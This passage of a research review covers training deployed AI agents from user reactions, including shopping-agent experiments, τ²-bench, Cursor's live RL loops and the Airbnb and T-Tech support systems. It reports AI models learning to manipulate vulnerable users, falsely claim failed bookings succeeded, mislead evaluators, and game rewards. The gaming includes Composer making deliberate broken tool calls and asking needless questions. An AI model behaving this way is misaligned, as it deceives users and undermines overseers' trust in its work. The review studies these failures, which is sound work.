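The models that judged themselves learned quickly at first. After a week, those that did not receive the user's words averaged 55 and those that did averaged 45, but all their scores had fallen by day 14. In five year-long deployments of the self-judging model that received the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and was 5 at the end of the year. A year-long deployment judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. Kongsilp also tried adapters (the small set of weights that the training changes) designed to protect earlier learning, but the scores still fell.

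Wrong lessons are one likely cause, because 17% to 47% of the lessons in the self-judged deployments were failed attempts. However, the comparison is flawed because some of the difference may come from extra training. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model retried with a hint, and a successful retry also gave a preference pair for DPO.

The skill being trained was also very simple. When feedback was based on the true outcome, training raised the share of test tasks in which the model bought something from 19% to 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. So a collapse in these experiments mostly means that the model stopped pressing the "Buy Now" button.

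### Three readers of polite reactions

The separate reader was a second small model that stayed frozen throughout each deployment. It received the request and the user's reaction, but not the shopping model's actions. It returned a positive score, a negative score or no verdict, and only positive scores created lessons.

The first version learned from about 45,000 reactions, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. It accepted at most seven lessons in 14 days, yet four of its five deployments ended with scores between 34 and 59. However, the simulated user was unrealistically plain, because it either stayed silent or used a fixed sentence for each outcome, such as "perfect" for a correct purchase.

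Kongsilp then introduced a user who could be vague, settle for a poor result or give up politely. A second version of the reader, trained on labels from a larger language model, ran in five deployments with this user. Two scored 55 and 57 on day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

In one of the collapsed deployments, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reaction the highest possible score, with 92% confidence, so the model trained on the failed run. Each collapsed deployment had learned from one to three such reactions on its first night. Once a model stops buying, it produces only failures, and each further misreading trains it on another one.

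The third version scored a reaction only after classifying it as a clear verdict on the result, so thanks for the effort did not affect the model's training. On recorded reactions from the previous experiment, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This was not an independent test, because the instructions for labelling the third version's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers message. The third version also recognised fewer plain statements of acceptance, 59% instead of 70%.

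Four of its five deployments scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from one case in which a user politely gave up. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judging, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, a tenth of the number that the true outcome provided. The small number of lessons may explain the decline, but the first reader's deployments had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp has not yet tested this explanation by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

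A larger reader model might make these mistakes too. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data for the third version classed about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them.

### How failed lessons relate to the final score

Across 97 two-week shopping deployments, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Excluding the deployments judged by the true outcome, which had no failed lessons, it was −0.61. Causation runs in both directions, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failed attempts as lessons.

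The first night gives better evidence because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping deployments that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, while none of the other 13 did. One wrong lesson can matter this much because the reader accepted at most six lessons on the first night, whereas in a large dataset many correct labels outnumber the random errors.

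### Customers who cannot see the outcome

The shoppers always knew whether a purchase was right. To remove this advantage, Kongsilp ran the third reader on τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench where success depends on changes to a database that the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days and were also tested on telecom tasks that they never practised.

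Only 89 of the 444 conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. In one, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent did not do it, and the customer replied that this was all they needed. The reader gave the top score with 99% confidence, which correctly matched the customer's reply.

After training on these lessons, the 1.7-billion-parameter agents solved 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. On airline tasks, their success fell from 25% to 2%, while agents trained on true outcomes improved from 28% to 35%. The agents trained on true outcomes still fell from 23% to 13% overall, as they got worse at telecom tasks. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks. With only three deployments per judge, the final difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The 0.6-billion-parameter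 agents did not collapse under either judge.

Real customers are less polite than simulated ones, so they would probably thank a failing agent less often. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a politeness rate of 50% for an ordinary simulated customer on τ²-bench and 15% for people. The 80% figure may therefore be too high for a real service. But real customers cannot see the database either, and even a less polite customer has no reason to complain if they believe the flights are cancelled.

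### Why a better reader corrects only one fault

The effect of the two faults depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let *p* be its success rate, *a* the chance that the reader accepts a successful run, and *b* the chance that it accepts a failed one. The share of lessons that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}, \qquad b=u\,r+(1-u)\,m$$

Here *u* is the share of failures after which the customer sincerely approves. The reader accepts a fraction *r* of those sincere approvals and mistakes a fraction *m* of the remaining reactions for approval. A better reader reduces *m* but does not change *u*.

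Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 jobs, and the reader accepts all 20. If every customer can see the outcome but the reader misreads a quarter of the reactions to failure, it also accepts 20 of the 80 failures, whereas a perfect reader would reject them all. If half the customers mistake a failure for a success, even a perfect reader accepts 40 failures. The developer could reduce *r* by making the reader stricter, but this would also discard sincere approval of successful jobs.

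Before training on τ²-bench, Kongsilp's third reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. At those rates, 89% of the lessons are correct for an agent that succeeds half the time, but only 48% are correct for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. Weak agents therefore need much more reliable approval than strong ones.

On airline tasks, the reader accepted only 6% of successes but 30% of failures, so approval was a sign of failure. This may be partly because some of these tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, which may also explain the thumbs-down in the refund example. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to rate customer-service agents, they included a separate answer for tasks that the agent correctly declined because of a policy, a distinction that a plain thumbs-down does not make.

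### Training can hide more of the outcome

The share of failures that customers fail to notice may also rise during training. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF with people who see only part of what a system did. The people judge a run by what they believe happened, so training maximises

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

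where *s* is what really happened, *o*(*s*) is the part that the person saw, *B* is the person's belief about what happened, and *G* is the true value of a run.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and the user believes an installation has an 80% chance of having succeeded if its log shows no errors. To the user, a failure with a visible error then looks worth 0, while the same failure with the error hidden looks worth 0.8. Training therefore rewards hiding the error, even if the user is honest and the developer reads every rating correctly.

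Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the run appears better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to make its work look good. They prove that if RLHF on partial views produces a worse policy than full information would, that policy shows at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the person always gets the same view of a given run and that the comparison data are unlimited.

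*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the remedy of showing people the outcome before they rate. In its main experiment, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B advised simulated customers on products whose features only the assistant could see. When customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but pushed the real value of their purchases below zero. In one case, the trained assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

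In the other version, a language model simulated what would happen after the purchase, and the customer rated the advice after seeing the result. Satisfaction and real value then rose together. The simulation used the products' actual features instead of the assistant's description, so false claims no longer helped the assistant. Liang and colleagues also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants. A support desk could get a similar benefit without a simulation by asking for the rating after the refund was due.

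People can also misjudge an answer that they see in full. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and working programs, false approvals increased much less, but overall approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the models' explanations of correct answers were not very convincing. A developer who looked only at approval might therefore choose the less accurate model.

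### How approval taught models to manipulate

A model can also change what users approve of, or adapt its behaviour to users who approve too easily. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used simulated users in four settings.

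| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political position | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

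In each round, language models playing the users rated the conversations. The researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Random variation in the model's replies made some slightly more flattering or misleading, and these earned higher ratings, so the model learned to manipulate users without being shown how.

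In the first experiments, all users rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from a description of their character in the prompt.

Average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time. The other 2%, the vulnerable users, approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90%. Giving everyone honest advice earns 79.0% approval. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises this to 80.2%, which the developer would see as a small improvement.

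The model could also identify vulnerable users when their description didn't mention gullibility. In another test, half the users were vulnerable and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to use this clue even faster. When both groups started with identical messages, the model had to find out during the conversation which users were vulnerable. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

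These results show that such behaviour can arise, but not how common it would be. The booking tool always failed, and the simulation gave users a good experience when they took harmful advice, which made them rate the model more highly. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Remedies that helped only in part

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even at 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests had already missed much of the problem, because with 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

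The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter's input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception, but discouraging a trip was harder to recognise as a way of hiding an error.

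### Later tests and evidence from real users

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited them less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

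The reversal seems to depend on the prompt. In the therapy-talk setting, the prompt cast the model as a therapist and explicitly described the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded more cautiously. In the action-advice setting, the model had to infer vulnerability from a message seeking validation, and larger models were better at this. When Eshuijs and colleagues added the therapist role and the description of the user to the action-advice setting and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern became similar to that in therapy talk.

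Safety training also reduced exploitation of vulnerable users. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited these users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while their safety-trained versions did so little or not at all. This protection may have been more effective because Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with five replies per message, which mainly reinforced behaviour that a model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead selected the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data.

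Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The model learned this distinction through reinforcement learning, and rarely mentioned in its written reasoning why it treated the users differently.

They also left the weights unchanged and had another language model repeatedly rewrite the system prompt to earn more reward. The resulting prompts explicitly described the strategy, and deleting those instructions reduced the harmful behaviour while keeping some of the legitimate improvement. In most runs, however, the researchers had asked the rewriting model to look for such loopholes, and they told the editing model which behaviour to remove.

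None of these experiments trained a frontier model, but ratings from Claude users suggest that the incentive exists in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 rated interactions. Interactions that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. This fits the problem of uninformed users, who can't object to a harm they haven't noticed.

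The ratings do not show what users would have thought of a better reply. Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but they tested an existing preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The rate of such problems changed little when they chose the replies that this model scored highest. Raw approval may thus be a riskier reward than a preference model trained on broader criteria. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 had already made this a practical concern.

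Complaints from real users can't simply replace approval either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined users' reactions in two collections of real chats and got mixed results when using the negative ones to improve a model. It also describes a user who praised a model for a reply that broke the model's safety rules.

### When the user sees only a team's final message

None of the experiments trained a team of agents, so the effects of these faults on a team can only be inferred. A misread reaction would probably do more damage in a team than with a single agent. If a customer politely gives up and all three support agents share the reward, the router's wrong category, the researcher's failed search and the writer's apology all count as successes. The customer's politeness may also depend mainly on the writer. If so, a friendlier writer could bring in more thanks for failed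 jobs, which would reward more of the researcher's mistakes.

Customers would also know less about the outcome. Suppose again that three agents each do their part well 80% of the time and that any error spoils the result. If customers always notice the writer's errors but notice earlier errors in only a quarter of the runs that contain them, they would approve 73% of runs, and 30% of the approved runs would contain an error they missed. With nine agents before the writer instead of two, that share would be 83%.

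The researcher would learn little because bad notes would be rewarded almost as often as good ones. With three agents, customers would approve 76% of the runs with good notes and 60% of those with bad notes. If they noticed every error, they would approve 64% of the runs with good notes and none of those with bad notes. Dividing the reward among the agents would not restore the missing information if the division were based on the same mistaken approval.

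A team of agents could also spread a manipulative strategy over several messages. The router might learn to flag customers who sound trusting, and the writer might learn to promise more to flagged customers. Each message could look harmless to a filter that checks one agent at a time.

The developer, unlike the customer, can see the full record. A program could reject any approved run in which the refund tool returned an error, so that the second customer's "Perfect, thank you" would no longer count as a success. This check works only for outcomes that the system records. It would also miss the behaviour that Williams and colleagues saw in the booking setting, because a writer that persuades customers not to ask for a refund never triggers an error.

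## Deployed work tools trained on accepted edits and staff corrections

People who use AI tools at work judge the output as part of the job. A programmer accepts a suggested line of code or types over it, and a support worker sends a drafted reply or rewrites it. Unlike the misinformed customers in the earlier experiments, they can usually see much of the work and need it to be right. The coding company Cursor has used such reactions to update its models within hours, and Airbnb and the technology company T-Tech have trained on labels and corrections from support staff. The evidence comes from the companies themselves. Each of Cursor's feedback loops trains a single model, and Airbnb trains three models separately. None of the companies reports training a team of agents on one shared verdict.

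### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. In September 2025 the model ran whenever a programmer typed a character or moved the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

One way to reduce unwanted code suggestions is to filter them. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival of Cursor, scored each suggestion with a small statistical model and hid any that scored below 15%. The model used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, instead describe training the Tab model itself to avoid making unwanted suggestions.

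In their example, Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The model learns this threshold by maximising the reward, without having to state the probability. A developer can choose any other threshold *t* by setting the reward to 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

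### Why Tab needs fresh suggestions

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which shows how to change the model's weights to raise the average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is a suggestion or silence, *R* is the reward, and π_θ is the Tab model. The method needs only one suggestion per request, so it avoids the problem that DPO and GRPO have when users see only one output. But the average must be over suggestions from the current model.

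Suppose the model can complete a line with A, which programmers accept 40% of the time, or B, which they accept 60% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.15 for A and 0.35 for B. The current model suggests each half the time, so over 100 suggestions A earns 7.5 in total and B earns 17.5, and training shifts the model towards B. If the previous model suggested A 80 times and B 20 times, the totals in its log are 12 for A and 7 for B. Treating that log as if the current model had produced it would shift the current model towards A, the worse completion.

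Developers can correct for this by weighting each old suggestion by how likely the current model is to write it, but the weights make training noisier as the current model diverges from the one that wrote the suggestions. Cursor instead releases each new version of its model to users and trains on their reactions. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The programmers who use Cursor judge the new outputs, whereas a program judged them in the controlled tests of fresh sampling.

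The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303. Programmers would get about as much help as before, while rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

Jackson and colleagues compared the new model only with the previous one. Showing how much the fresh data contributed would require a comparison with a model trained on logged acceptances. The acceptance rate is also close to what the model was rewarded for, and a model could raise the rate by offering only short, obvious completions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* is therefore more informative, because it reports both a 12% higher acceptance rate for Copilot and 20% more characters that users accepted and kept.

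GitHub uses reinforcement learning to train its model that suggests the next edit. A large reasoning model scores the edits against written criteria, including how easy the displayed change is to read. This method doesn't have to wait for user feedback, but it uses the grading model's scores in place of users' judgement.

### An agent updated every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out requests by searching a codebase, editing files and running commands. Cursor trains it mostly in simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts each coding problem several times in a copy of a Cursor session, and training reinforces the better attempts. Cursor also adds rewards for good coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished.

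The hardest part of a coding session to simulate is the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, therefore add a live loop:

1. Serve the current version and collect billions of tokens of user interactions.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Update all the model's weights.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse.
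5. Release it if the results are good.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. A cycle takes about five hours, so all or nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Even with this data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

Jackson and colleagues do not give the reward formula, but *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses to judge the agent in live tests. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code that remains in the codebase after a fixed time. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's reply and counts moving on to the next feature as satisfaction and pasting in an error report as dissatisfaction. The judge in OpenClaw-RL treats simulated users' replies in much the same way.

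Cursor tested the live loop with Composer 1.5 on users who let the editor choose their model. An A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes, an 80% share of edits that stayed would rise to about 82%, and a 10% share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up would fall to 9.7%. These improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Some of the drop in dissatisfaction could be due to faster responses rather than better code.

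The reactions depend on the users as well as the code. Cursor studied its users and found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. The agent acceptance rate rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience. In separate usage data, Cursor reports that the most engaged 10% of users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If the loop weighted every token equally, each of those heavy users would count about 18 times as much as the average user in the other 90%.

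### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Both exploited the way Cursor turned user interactions into training data.

Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken call gets no penalty because it is discarded. Training makes real attempts less likely, and this can make broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

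In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that asking was never the worse option. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise editing.

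Tab has a similar incentive by design, since its reward favours making no suggestion over suggesting an edit that the programmer will probably reject. That works for Tab because the programmer has not asked for anything and can keep typing. A programmer who has asked Composer for a change still needs it after answering the question, and Composer's reward did not account for that delay.

### Do real users expose cheating?

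Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. The model can exploit every part of the system that collects data and calculates rewards. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users need working code and will object if they don't get it. Each attempt to cheat therefore alerts developers to a flaw in the system.

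The post's own examples only partly support this argument. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the rate of editing, and the post does not attribute this to user complaints. The broken tool calls may have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance could not affect training. A user's objection helps only if the developer records it and the reward accounts for it. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and reward hacking happens where it fails to do so.

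Users are more likely to expose some faults than others. If the code crashes, a programmer will probably paste the error into the next message. A security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and a measure like Keep Rate would count the faulty code as a success while it stayed in place.

Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from a codebase. In one task, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents. While training Composer 2, Cursor also saw the model write long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal, and added rewards to correct such behaviour when necessary.

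One clear advantage of live training is that it removes the difference between simulated training and real use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward. A model trained on real sessions can still exploit mistakes in the reward.

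### One model does all the coding

Both of Cursor's loops update a single model, so they provide no evidence about dividing users' feedback among agents. A related problem arises on long tasks, when Composer 2 runs out of context, summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In simulated training, Cursor gives the final reward to everything the model wrote in the run, including the summaries, which is like giving the same reward to every agent in a team. If a summary leaves out crucial information and the run fails, that kind of summary becomes less likely, but so do the good steps in the same run.

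For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback on individual messages, using hints similar to those in OpenClaw-RL. For example, if the model calls a tool that does not exist, the hint lists the available tools. The hints address behaviour Cursor wanted to correct, such as tool errors and coding style, rather than complaints from users.

Heule and Katz expect coding tools to use separate agents for planning, quick edits and debugging. In their view, the harness, the software that gives the models their instructions and tools, handles the coordination. A developer could therefore improve how the agents work together by changing how the harness assigns work, without training them together.

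### Cursor since mid-2026

Cursor's model line-up has changed since these reports. On 8 July 2026, Cursor removed its documentation pages for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 and added one for Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, according to Tech Dev Notes' change log, *Cursor Docs* (2026). By September, the market-research firm IDC (2026) was referring to SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor.

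The newer models still learn from user data. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens of real interactions between developers and agents. Training on these records can teach a model how agents work in a codebase, but this is different from rewarding the current model's actions based on how users react.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that Grok 4.5 wrote new worked examples for the next version, and that the developers filtered out faulty ones before reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. According to Cursor, Grok 4.7 had a longer run of reinforcement learning, with more weight on problems that take many hours. These announcements do not mention a live feedback loop. In August, Cursor still offered Composer for everyday coding where speed and cost matter, but did not say whether the five-hour updates continued.

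Longer tasks would make such a loop harder to run. In March, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents that work in the background for hours to receive less frequent but clearer feedback, because users would judge a complete result. If a task takes eight hours and the model is updated every five hours, users will be judging the work of a version that has already been replaced.

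### Support staff who label replies as they work

Support staff can give more detailed feedback than customers because they know the company's rules and can see why a suggested reply is wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Airbnb in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, where "agent" means a human support worker. In Airbnb's system, a retrieval model finds possibly relevant documents, a ranking model selects the best ones, and a generation model uses them to write replies.

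The worker sees two suggested replies and gives four kinds of label:

- Preference: which reply is better, and whether it is slightly, clearly or significantly better.
- Adoption: whether the worker will use the reply, and why.
- Relevance: whether the documents behind the reply were relevant.
- Missing knowledge: what else the system should have consulted.

This feedback avoids much of the credit-assignment problem because support workers evaluate each stage separately. In the refund example, a worker could mark the page on pending authorisations as relevant but reject the curt reply. The retrieval and ranking models learn from the document labels, and the generation model learns from the reply labels. Airbnb trains each model separately, so the experiment does not test agents that learn to work together.

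Human reviewers and a language model check the labels against what the worker did. They look for contradictions, such as a worker who prefers reply A but sends reply B, or who calls a policy irrelevant and then gives the customer advice based on it. Another check catches workers who tell the customer a refund amount but do not record that the system lacked this information.

A language model then filters the training data, partly to remove examples whose replies did not follow instructions. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for retrieval and ranking and 34.5% of those for generation. Filtering improved retrieval and citations but made no statistically significant difference to helpfulness or correctness.

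### Results of the Airbnb pilot

Forty workers labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per worker per day. Their labels were more consistent with their replies than the labels from Airbnb's earlier offline process, which used spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool. Agreement rose from 0.64 to 0.83 for preferences, from 0.72 to 0.78 for adoption, and from 0.44 to 0.92 for relevance. Higher agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a worker who misunderstands a policy can label and answer a case in the same wrong way.

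In a second experiment with about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues compared labels given during the conversation with labels given afterwards. Immediate labelling clearly helped only with missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5%, compared with 63.9% for later labels. The improvement over the earlier process may therefore come from better tools or from workers judging their own cases.

The researchers also trained the models on each set of labels. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

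| Measure | Before | Offline labels | Labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The live labels gave the best result on every measure, but the offline labels alone achieved about 40% to 70% of each improvement. The test cases came from the new labelling system, which may have favoured the models trained on its data. The live system also shortened the update cycle from three months to weeks.

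In direct comparisons, people preferred the new model's replies 60% of the time and the old model's 33%. Workers' adoption of suggestions rose by 4.5%. The gain depended on the model's starting point. When the researchers repeated the training with other models, helpfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.64 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Checking workers' stated preferences against the replies they sent was useful. Training only on clear or significant preferences raised helpfulness from 0.69 to 0.77 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only the examples in which the worker also adopted the reply gave a helpfulness score of 0.72 and raised the citation score to 0.137.

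The median times for the four labelling steps add up to almost six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for each worker. The participants were as productive as colleagues who did not label, but their customers expected an answer within hours rather than seconds. Zhao and colleagues warn that workers could tire of labelling over a longer period.

### What operators' corrections taught

T-Tech's system takes less of the workers' time because they only approve a proposed action or take a different one. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy with 7 billion parameters that works in the same software as T-Tech's support operators. The policy reads the chat and the state of the screen, then chooses the next action, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or sending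 a message.

T-Tech introduced the system in three stages. The policy first learned to imitate operators from records of their work. It then worked as a copilot that carried out harmless steps itself but needed an operator's approval for critical ones, such as sending a message or closing a chat. In the final stage, a second model, called a critic, determined which critical actions could go ahead without approval.

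When an operator rejected a suggestion during the copilot stage, the system recorded what the operator did instead. Borovkov and colleagues tested what these corrections added to ordinary work records. Accuracy here means the share of actions that matched the operator's, allowing for some differences in message wording.

| Ordinary records | Corrections | Accuracy on ordinary work | Accuracy on rejected cases |
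|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.3% | 14.9% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.1% | 25.7% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.1% | 20.0% |

Training on corrections helped most in cases like those where operators had rejected earlier suggestions, and did almost no harm elsewhere as long as the training data included enough ordinary work. The policy still chose the same action as the operator in only about a quarter of these cases. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because several actions can be acceptable and the test counts only the operator's choice as correct.

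### Why preference tuning made the policy worse

Borovkov and colleagues also turned the corrections into preference pairs and used them to train the policy further offline. Accuracy on ordinary work fell from 76.0% to 70.0% with DPO and to 68.7% with anchored preference optimisation, a related method. The researchers give three likely reasons.

The pairs came only from cases where an operator had intervened. These cases are harder than usual, so training on them moved the policy away from the routine work that makes up most of the job.

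Many rejected suggestions were also acceptable. The researchers estimated the reasons for 9,370 rejections by reviewing 100 examples from each of seven groups. The model was wrong in 43.2% of cases, but its suggestion was acceptable in 37.2%. In those cases, the operator might have preferred to soften the wording, add an emoji or make an optional check first. Another 6.9% involved system limits, such as the model being unable to see a customer's photo, and the rest had various causes. DPO treats the rejected action as worse in every pair, so it also discourages acceptable suggestions.

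Finally, some types of action appeared much more often on one side of the pairs. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs the operator clicked a button where the model proposed writing a message, and in the other 20 the operator wrote a message where the model proposed clicking. If training makes clicking more likely everywhere, with a difference of 0.5 inside the DPO formula, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57 even though the policy has learned nothing about when to click.

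The experiment does not separate these causes or prove that preference training is worse than imitation with the same data, because the successful imitation runs mixed corrections with ordinary records, while the preference pairs came only from rejected suggestions. Each pair also covered only a single step, since an operator who takes over interrupts the policy's plan. Borovkov and colleagues suggest that judgements of whole runs would be more reliable, because whether a step is right can depend on what follows it. Collecting these judgements would require a safe copy of the support software in which the policy could finish its plan.

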